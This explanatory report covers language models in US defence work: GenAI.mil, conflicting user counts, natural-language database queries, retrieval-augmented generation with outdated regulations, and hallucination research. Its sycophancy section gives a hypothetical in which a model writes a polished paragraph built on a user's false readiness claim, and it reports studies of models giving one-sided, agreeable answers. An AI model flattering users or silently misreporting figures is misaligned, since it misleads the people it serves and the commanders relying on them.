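# Agentic tools, natural-language interfaces and retrieval-augmented generation in defence work: what they are and what can go wrong

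## Language models and the military platforms that carry them

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. Since December 2025 the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) has offered commercial language models to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors through a single web platform, GenAI.mil, and its leaders want people to use the models every day. Three technologies turn a language model into a working tool, but all three depend on the model and share its faults. A natural-language interface lets someone operate software by writing or speaking ordinary sentences instead of using menus, forms or code. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its answer.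 An agent is a system in which the model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software.

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that restyled the DoD as the Department of War, and Pentagon releases use that name. But an official change needs an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

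### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or a syllable. Take the opening "Tighten the wheel nuts to". For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. A one-page answer takes several hundred such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a text x1 … xn is

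P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this loop looks up whether the sentence is true.

The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and repeatedly adjust its parameters (internal numbers, of which large models have many billions) to make each token that comes next in the text slightly more probable. They then train it further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of answers so that it behaves like an assistant. After that they freeze the parameters, so what a user types affects the answers in that conversation without changing the model.

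In the wheel-nut example, a model trained on thousands of workshop manuals will put high probabilities on numbers of the right size, followed by the right unit. If the training text did not include the manual for that truck, the number is not based on it, but the sentence is just as fluent. A fluent statement that is false, or that its sources do not support, is usually called a hallucination. The same process generates correct and invented figures, so they look the same on the screen.

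The prompt is the text a user submits, such as a question, an instruction or a pasted document. The model may also receive text the user never sees, such as standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The context window is everything the model can take into account at once, including the prompt, those instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps. The window has a fixed size, which in many current commercial models is hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a long book. A regulation outside the window can affect the answer only through whatever traces of it training left in the model's parameters.

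Those traces are a poor guide to a unit's own affairs. Maintenance logs, standing orders and contract files sit on closed networks, so the developers never had them to train on. Training also stops at a certain date, so it leaves out later amendments to regulations. The model doesn't learn the files through use either. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's edition of ChatGPT, keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it for training, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. This helps secrecy, but it also means the model learns nothing about a unit's trucks from the questions people ask about them. For regulations on public websites, the training text may have included an old edition, and the user then gets a mostly accurate summary of rules that no longer apply.

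Suppose a sergeant asks a language model to summarise the maintenance regulation for the unit's trucks. In plain chat, the model answers from its training and any text the sergeant has pasted into the prompt. With retrieval, software first searches a collection of regulations and places the matching passages in the context window for the model to summarise. An agent might find the regulation, summarise it, compare it with the unit's inspection records and draft work orders for the overdue trucks. It chooses each step itself and acts through tool calls, which are requests from the model to other software.

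Real platforms combine these techniques. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists GenAI.mil features including conversational chat, file uploads, retrieval from user-supplied documents, "deep research" functions and web grounding. Grounding ties an answer to identified sources, but the answer can still misreport them. A sergeant who gets a confident summary may not notice which of these features produced it.

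### What an Impact Level certifies

Officials often cite GenAI.mil's security authorisation, which requires two terms to understand. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that law or policy requires people to protect. Typical examples are personnel records, contractors' bids and export-controlled technical drawings. Impact Levels (IL) are the Pentagon's grades for cloud services, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Vincent describes IL5 as the highest authorisation for environments that store and process non-public, sensitive unclassified data. IL6, the next grade up, allows classified data up to secret.

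*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War's launch release, says that all tools on GenAI.mil are certified for CUI and IL5, "making them secure for operational use". It also credits Gemini's RAG and its grounding in Google Search with making outputs reliable and dramatically reducing the risk of hallucination, but gives no measurements to support this. An IL5 authorisation is based on a review of how a service stores, encrypts and separates data, and who can access it. Reviewers do not check whether a summary of a maintenance regulation is correct, so a fully authorised model can still give the wrong torque value.

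The IL5 authorisation also does not allow anyone to put secret documents into the tool. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was going to extend the models to SIPR (its secret network), JWICS (top secret) and special access programmes. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had written in July, citing the trade outlet Defense One, that the platform already hosted products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others at Impact Levels 6 and 7. That is hard to reconcile with Mazol's description of the extension as still to come. It is also hard to reconcile with Edwards's own article, which quotes Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, as still "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. Perhaps the companies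 had agreements to supply classified networks separately from the platform.

### From NIPRGPT to three commercial models

Military staff had chat assistants before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) opened NIPRGPT in 2024 as an experiment on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The Army built CamoGPT. Some organisations bought access to Ask Sage, a commercial product that puts models from several vendors behind one interface. Harper quotes Mazol recalling "homebrew, bespoke models" from AFRL and elsewhere. Some early users questioned what GenAI.mil added to the three tools it replaced, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

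In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Google's product went live first. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that on 9 December 2025 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised AI on three million desktops by the end of that week, for organisational, intelligence and warfighting uses. The rollout began abruptly, with a pop-up that told staff "I want YOU to use AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez relays that one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. According to the account from Joint Base San Antonio, staff learned that the message was genuine from posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption".

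DefenseScoop reported that by 2 February 2026 every military service except the Coast Guard had declared GenAI.mil its platform of choice. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime. In March the platform gained Agent Designer, a tool staff use to build their own agents. A senior official said in the spring that they had built about 100,000.

In June, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's department-wide AI work, moved the search engine GAMECHANGER to GenAI.mil and retired its separate home. GAMECHANGER searches more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO (2026) said the move would widen access, and in another version of the notice it said the data would go into Google's Gemini Enterprise first. This may matter more to the sergeant with the trucks than a newer model would, because retrieval can put the regulation's actual text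 in the context window if the collection includes it.

The second and third models took much longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. Officials signed an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025 and promised its Grok models "soon" in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. They announced the partnership with OpenAI on 9 February 2026. Work on a version of ChatGPT fit for CUI began only that month, and in June an OpenAI official still expected deployment in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Both models arrived on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude, which officials had also promised, stayed off the platform after a dispute over contract terms.

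ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are saved configurations of the assistant for recurring tasks. The Department of War intends it for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government, which the Pentagon lists under the supplier name Starshield AI, has fast, expert and automatic reasoning modes. The department gives market research for procurement staff and supply chain management as examples of its use. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text work. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the attraction of having all three as "a first, second and third opinion". Agreement among the models is usually weaker evidence than agreement among people who have each examined the problem. The models' developers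 drew on much of the same public text, so the models can share a mistake, and none of them learned the unit's files in training.

By November 2026 the CDAO, the office in charge, had become the Super Intelligence Office, after a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term marks no technical milestone, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue. In September, Stanley's practical worry was limited computing capacity. He told the conference covered by Harper that the department needed to choose models of the right size for each job because running them costs so much.

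Staff also use language models outside GenAI.mil. A GenAI Task Force sends its people to work alongside units and build tools on GenAI.mil, the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and control and for combining intelligence. The Army has a separate chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers from a curated set of approved procedures. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* covers both the task force and the chatbot.

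### How many people use it

Officials and reporters have applied the word "users" to several different quantities. The largest, three million, is the number of people who can log in. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". On the same day, the Pentagon claimed a little over one million users in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

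Most official figures for "unique" or "discrete" users count everyone who has used the platform at least once since launch. That total can only rise, because it still includes people who tried the tool once in December and never came back. In June, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported Michael's figure of 1.5 million personnel. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described them as daily users. The prompt count makes that very doubtful. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, which is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. If 1.5 million people each entered one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days.

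The sources also date the starting figure of 80,000 differently. Constantin places it at the December launch, while Mazol used it for everyone in the department who had any generative AI tool when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. Either way, it is a count of people using the older tools, so comparing it with cumulative log-ins on GenAI.mil exaggerates the growth.

In September Mazol said that 1.7 million of three million people had used the platform, and that about half a million, or one in six, seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days after his talk, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures cannot both be current counts of people, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's total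 may have been out of date, since Stanley had already given 1.7 million by early July. Or the two officials may have been counting different things, with one counting people and the other counting accounts or sessions. The half million is the best available guide to regular use, but it is one official's rough estimate.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
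| 23 Apr 2026 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete" users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May 2026 | 1.3 million | Users, no period given | CDO Magazine |
| 12 Jun 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using it, no period given | DefenseScoop |
| 15 Jun 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users", probably a mislabelled total | Constantin |
| 23 Jun 2026 | Over 1.6 million | People who have ever used it | CDAO |
| 31 Aug 2026 | Over 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | Department of War |
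| 22 Sep 2026 | About 500,000 | Near-daily "power users" | Harper |
| 24 Sep 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week, in conflict with the totals | Graham |

### NATO and France

NATO bought a platform that includes language models before GenAI.mil existed. Its communications and information agency concluded the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO, a version of the Palantir software, in March 2025, and the alliance's military headquarters, SHAPE, announced it the following month. SHAPE said the system combines language models with other machine learning for intelligence, planning and targeting. Its users are in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations.

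France has preferred a domestic supplier. Its defence ministry runs an assistant, GenIAl, on its internal network for office work such as summarising documents. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI that gives all the armed services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

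## Natural-language interfaces: asking in ordinary words

The chat page of GenAI.mil is a natural-language interface because staff operate it in ordinary sentences. Keyword search also accepts ordinary words, but it only matches them against documents and lists the hits. A form offers preset options. A command language has a fixed grammar and returns an error message when a command breaks it, whereas a chat page usually just answers a vague sentence.

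The interface is separate from the model behind it. One model can serve a chat page, a voice assistant and a button in a spreadsheet, and some interfaces use no language model. *NLI4DB* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reviews systems for querying databases in ordinary language and groups their methods of interpreting a question into rule-based, machine-learning and hybrid.

### From a sentence to a result

Suppose a logistics officer asks "How many of our 500 vehicles are ready?" through an interface with access to the unit's maintenance database. In Liu and Xu's outline, the software first prepares the sentence (splitting it into words, for instance), then works out what the words refer to, and then translates the request into a language the database can execute. A language model can do all three. For many databases the target language is SQL, or Structured Query Language, and the query might be:

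`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM vehicles WHERE status = 'full'`

The database runs the query and returns a number, which the model puts into a sentence. Some tasks don't need the translation step. To shorten a memo, for example, the model needs only the text in its context window. If the officer's chat page has no connection to the database, the model should reply that it lacks the records, but it may write a plausible number instead.

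In *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices*, Molek, Fronteddu and colleagues (2025) built a small military version of the full sequence. One of them works at the Army Research Laboratory. Their database described 13 sensor towers at an Army range in New Mexico. A model wrote a query from the user's question, a description of the database and one example. A model then wrote the reply from the question and the database's output. The user never saw the query. The four models tested were small enough to run on a laptop, and each wrote queries that fetched the necessary data for at least five of seven test questions. Seven questions are too few to establish an error rate.

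The more useful part of that work is its list of failures. A query can run without error and still fetch the wrong thing, such as tower 8 when the user asked about tower 3, perhaps because the example in the prompt mentioned tower 8. An empty result may mean that the query was wrong or that the thing does not exist, and one of the seven questions concerned a tower 22 that did not exist. A user who cannot see the query has little to help them spot a wrong result or interpret an empty one.

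The meaning of a follow-up question depends on how the system interpreted the first one. If the officer next asks "How many of those are in B Company?", "those" depends on the definition of readiness used in the first query. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a test of answering database questions over several turns, found that follow-up tasks were harder for models than opening ones.

### One question, two numbers

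In the officer's database, 412 vehicles are fully capable, meaning they can perform all their missions. Another 43 can perform some of them. The query above counts only the first group and gives 412, or 82.4%. A query that counts both groups gives 455, or 91%. Each figure is correct for the vehicles it covers, and the interface can return either as a one-line answer with no caveat.

Military organisations use both definitions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) that the Army reports the share of ground vehicles that can perform all their missions. The Marine Corps reports the share that can perform at least one, so a Humvee with a broken radio but a working engine and weapons could still count as available. The Army's goal is 90% fully capable, which the officer's fleet misses at 82.4% but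 appears to beat at 91%.

The gap can be wider. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the US F-35 fleet was 44% mission capable and 25% fully mission capable in fiscal year 2025. Those rates also depend on the choice of denominator, which excludes aircraft not in a unit's possession. If 30 of the officer's unready vehicles were at a depot and the query left them out, the two answers would become 87.7% and 96.8%, so the same records could produce four different percentages, all calculated correctly.

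Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, call this a silent choice. They tested for it with sets of three requests that differ only in one choice of calculation. Two requests each spell out a different interpretation, and the third leaves the choice open. For example, "the average rental price per day" can be read in two ways for two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

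Across 204 such sets, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI returned both answers to the open request in only 15–58% of the sets where they could compute both. They mentioned a choice of interpretation in 38–70% of all sets. When a model missed an interpretation, it could compute it on direct request in 72–94% of those sets, so the models were mostly failing to report answers they could compute. The prompt had told them to state their assumptions and supply alternatives, so an officer who types a question without those instructions may well get worse results.

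These percentages do not show how often everyday questions go wrong, because Xu and colleagues deliberately tested kinds of choice that had caused failures on existing tests. They also studied choices of calculation, such as how to treat ties or missing values, whereas the readiness question depends on a definition. But *BIRD-INTERACT* also traced failures to ambiguity: in a sample of 50, over 80% occurred because the system had not fully resolved it.

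Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the problem because they accept only one answer per question. Xu and colleagues examined 79 questions with two valid interpretations from BIRD, a widely used test set. Accepting either interpretation raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. So a system can lose marks for a defensible answer, and it gets no credit for telling the user that the question has another valid interpretation.

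### Stating the interpretation

A better reply to the officer would be: "412 of 500 vehicles (82.4%) are fully capable. A further 43 can perform at least one mission; including them gives 455 (91%)." With the extra sentence, the officer can see which figure to compare with the Army's goal.

Designers have tried several ways of handling ambiguous requests. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a system that detects ambiguous phrases and asks the user multiple-choice questions, which they can answer without knowing about databases. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) presents a visual interface that shows which interpretations are still unresolved. Xu and colleagues instead had the software decide first whether a request was ambiguous and then answer each interpretation separately. In their tests, compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests with every interpretation covered by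 29–63 percentage points, without lowering precision on clear requests. In a simulated conversation, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question did.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes another approach, in which an organisation keeps its definitions of measures outside the query instead of leaving the model to choose them. Before answering, the software checks each result against the definition, including whether the query applied the right filters and time period. This seems the natural solution for readiness, since an Army regulation already defines the term. Someone would still have to enter the definition and keep it current.

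None of this fixes the underlying database. *GROUND* (2026) cites two benchmarks on which models that did well on public test databases did much worse on the more complex databases that companies use. Military maintenance systems are probably more like the company databases. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* adds that the Army's incentives for reporting data often lead people to neglect its quality. If a mechanic never recorded the broken radio, the vehicle will count as fully capable however carefully the term is defined.

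### Why models invent answers

When an interface chooses how to interpret a question without telling the user, it at least returns a true count of something. When a model has no records to query, or the question concerns general knowledge, it may invent the figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to two stages of training.

During the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but it can learn arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, only if they appear in that text. The share of these arbitrary facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many more never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

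Their general result compares producing statements with judging them. Take an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

where V/E is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both are small for a well-trained model and a question with one right answer among many wrong ones, such as a birthday with its 364 wrong dates. If the model sorts no better than a coin toss, the right-hand side comes close to 1, and nearly every such statement it writes will be wrong. A torque value that appears in one obscure manual has much in common with a birthday.

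Further training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be 2p − 1, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when p was above one half. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the industry's tests is convenient for a developer, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

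Human ratings add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose judgments guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models overestimate how likely they are to be right. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their own certainty reasonably accurately on multiple-choice questions. A model may therefore have usable information about its own uncertainty that doesn't show in its written answers.

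### How often they do it

Published hallucination rates range from a few per cent to well over half, and much of the variation comes from how researchers question the models and count hallucinations. The tests below used public models without document retrieval, not the Pentagon's versions.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented the names of software packages while writing code, using about 40,000 answers from each. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages mentioned were invented. The best model of 2024 had scored 3.59% in an earlier study, so the best rate had not improved. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer (2.15%), because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

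Refusals matter just as much in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities. Two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave matching descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30% of its answers and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions. An organisation can lower its hallucination rate by choosing a more cautious model, but staff may stop asking it questions.

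"Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had lower hallucination rates than standard models in the computer-terminal tasks of *HalluWorld* (2026): 5.9–21.0%, against 26.3–56.5%. But the comparison is not fair, because the reasoning models could produce up to 16,384 tokens of output and the standard models only 256.

The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about terms and entities that do not exist. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a term meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking what a term means implies that it exists, and models often accept that assumption.

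### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Suppose the officer writes, "We're above the 90% goal, so draft a paragraph for the commander." The officer's claim is false because the Army's goal applies to fully capable vehicles, and only 82.4% of the fleet is fully capable. A sycophantic model would write a well-written paragraph using the 91% figure.

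Training on human ratings is one likely cause of sycophancy, because raters prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes. Training for friendliness may be another. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which reports that making models warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and counted the considerations each offered for and against a participant's position. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The trend since 2024 has been slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136), which gives no reason to expect newer models alone to solve the problem. Even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions, but it is less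 relevant to the officer's paragraph, where the mistake is factual and the draft goes to somebody else.

### Does ordinary language remove the need for training?

Promoters of these interfaces often claim that anyone who can write a sentence can use them, which is mostly true of operating the software. Molek and colleagues hid the query so that personnel in the field would not have to learn a database language. An officer who would once have waited for an analyst can now get a count in seconds.

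The Pentagon's experience supports a narrower claim about training. BGR, drawing on DefenseScoop, reported that GenAI.mil launched without training or technical guidance and that some staff struggled to fit it into their work or to balance it against their own judgment. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an official account from the day after the launch, mentions online training. Courses therefore existed, but most staff could not have taken one before they got the tool. Seven months later the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, said that some Marines "just jump in" while others were very hesitant. "Training is really the key," he said in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. Clark was talking mainly about getting more people to use the platform, and neither he nor BGR compared the accuracy of trained and untrained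 users.

Lopez also reports that the tool reminds users to double-check everything. For a database answer, that means comparing the query the software generated with the question the user asked. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) calls this the verification burden and cites research in which users struggled to find and repair errors in generated SQL. Hiding the query saves untrained users from reading code, but it also removes the best evidence of what the software counted. A reasonable compromise is to show in plain language how the software interpreted the question, provided this matches the query that ran.

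Staff therefore need to learn the subject matter instead of syntax. The officer has to know that "ready" has two official meanings, ask which one the number is based on, and find out whether the chat page can reach the maintenance database. An experienced analyst would probably have asked "Ready for what?" before counting anything, so an officer who bypasses the analyst gets the answer sooner but has to think of that question alone.

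## Retrieval-augmented generation: answers drawn from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to reduce made-up answers by giving the model the text of a regulation to answer from. A sergeant who asks about the maintenance rules for the unit's trucks gets an answer with a citation to check. The answer can still be wrong, because the document collection may hold an old edition, the search may miss the right passage, or the model may misuse the text it retrieves.

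### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, because a whole regulation covers too many subjects to match well with one question. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) split software documentation into chunks of 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks shared 50 tokens, so that a sentence at a boundary might appear whole in one of them. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance* (Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) used passages averaging 63 words for an Air Force manual written largely in bullet points. Short passages suit precise questions, but they can separate a rule from its exceptions. If "every 30 days" is in one chunk and "except vehicles in storage" is in the next, the search may return only the rule.

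An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the passage's embedding. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software stores each vector with its passage.

When the sergeant asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with each passage's vector d by cosine similarity:

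cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖) = (q1d1 + … + qndn) / (√(q1² + … + qn²) × √(d1² + … + dn²))

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors means that only their directions affect the result, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0.

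The software ranks the passages by this score and keeps the best k. The standard system that Huwiler and colleagues tested kept five, and Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) kept six in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A larger k makes the system less likely to miss the right passage, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text. Some systems add a slower model that compares the question directly with each top-ranked passage and reorders the list.

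Finally, the software puts the question and the chosen passages in the context window, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then generates text one token at a time, as it always does. Nothing in this step forces the answer to match the passages, and in many systems the model generates the citations the same way.

### Retraining, pasting and web search

Retraining puts new material into the model's parameters. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 public US defence publications, about 126 million tokens. They filtered the text and trained an open model with eight billion parameters on it, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. A model trained this way can learn military vocabulary and concepts, but someone has to train it again when the Army amends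 a manual, whereas with RAG they only have to replace the file. RAG can also show the reader the passage it supplied, while a retrained model has no record of which page a fact came from. The two methods can be combined, as when Park and colleagues used retrieval to help write their training answers.

Pasting in a whole file avoids the search. The publications in that collection average about 15,600 tokens, so most would fit in a current context window. If the sergeant already has the right regulation, pasting it in may well be the best choice, since the model gets every exception along with the rule. The full collection, however, is more than a hundred times the size of even a million-token window. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* lists "context overrun" among the problems of using language models on Air Force data, along with hallucination and fabricated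 sources.

A model can also misreport a document it has been given. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a test in which a model listed the legal sources cited in 50 court judgments and the reason for each citation. The paper reports that 80% of those reasons matched how the judge used the source.

Web search can supply a model with text in much the same way as RAG, with public web pages as the collection. The user's organisation doesn't choose those pages, and a web search engine cannot reach standing orders on a closed network.

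### The old regulation ranks first

Suppose the sergeant asks, "How often must we inspect truck brakes?" The collection holds two editions of the regulation. The wording, dates and scores in this example are invented.

| Edition | Passage | In force | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Units must inspect truck brakes every 60 days." | 1 March 2022 to 31 January 2026 | 0.84 |
| 2026 | "Units must inspect truck brakes every 30 days, or every 14 days for vehicles used in sand." | From 1 February 2026 | 0.81 |

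The old passage scores higher because the new one contains an extra condition that the question doesn't mention. If the software passes on only the best match, the sergeant gets "every 60 days" with an accurate citation to a real Army regulation. The search has worked as intended, because the cosine formula measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question and doesn't account for whether a rule is still in force.

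Real amendments produce the same problem. *TimelyRAG* (2026) points out that they usually keep most of the old wording and change a few key clauses. Successive editions are therefore hard to tell apart by meaning. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", and a question about it has nearly identical similarity to both versions.

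The remedy is to store each passage's dates and status with its text and to filter before ranking. For a question about date t, the software keeps a passage only if

start date ≤ t < date superseded

In October 2026 this removes the 2022 edition, and the passage that scored 0.81 comes first. But if the sergeant is investigating a brake failure from December 2025, t is December 2025 and the 60-day rule applies. Always choosing the newest edition would get that case wrong. Prior and colleagues built questions of this kind from German law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample without a judge's approval in March 2017, five months before an amendment allowed it.

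One date per document may not be enough, because an amendment can change a single paragraph, and the change can take effect after the date of the document containing it. *TimelyRAG* therefore matches dates clause by clause.

Huwiler and colleagues tested how much version filtering improves answers, using 100 questions they wrote about 34 versioned software documents. With the strongest of their three language models, standard RAG answered 58% correctly, and their own system, which tracks versions, answered 90%. On the 20 questions about the content of a specific version, the scores were 55% and 100%. They designed both the test and the winning system. Twenty questions is a small sample, but a 45-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

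### When both editions reach the model

A system that keeps five passages may well pass both editions to the model and leave it to choose, or it may find only the old one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources had replaced an earlier answer. To test how an outdated document affects a model's answers, they took questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval and added one such document.

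With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned its correct answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. This is a problem for RAG, because designers commonly use such instructions to stop models from answering from memory. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

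Those rates cover only questions the model could already answer correctly. It usually doesn't know a unit's internal rules, so it will probably repeat the old rule even more often.

Labelling a passage with its date helps less than one might expect. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same historical document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. For the truck regulation, "superseded on 1 February 2026" would therefore be a much better label than "2022 edition".

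In *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, Stenson (2026) reports that an AI tool used an outdated manual to write a question for an Army doctrine test, and that the person creating the test caught the error only because they were an expert. Stenson does not say whether the tool had retrieved the manual or learned it in training.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a system finds the right passage for 90% of questions and uses it correctly 95% of the time. When it misses the passage, it still gets 20% of the answers right, through luck or training. These figures are illustrative. The share of correct answers is

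0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875, or 87.5%

Of 200 answers, 25 would be wrong, 16 because the search missed the right passage and nine because the model misused it after the system found it. In those nine, the citation could still be correct. Halving the misses would raise accuracy to 91.25%, compared with 89.75% for halving the misuse. Questions that need several passages are harder. If the system finds each of two passages 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time.

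Tests on military documents give some idea of how accurate retrieval is in practice. *Didact* (Bodhankar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that searches public Australian defence documents and research records. For 50 test questions, it ranked the right document first 68% of the time and in the top two 76% of the time. Most of the 16 questions where the right document wasn't first involved a neighbouring document in the same series. The retrieved text still covered about 90% of the reference answers on average, as scored by a language model, presumably because neighbouring documents overlap. A neighbouring document may be good enough for an overview of policy, but a neighbouring maintenance manual could be for a different truck.

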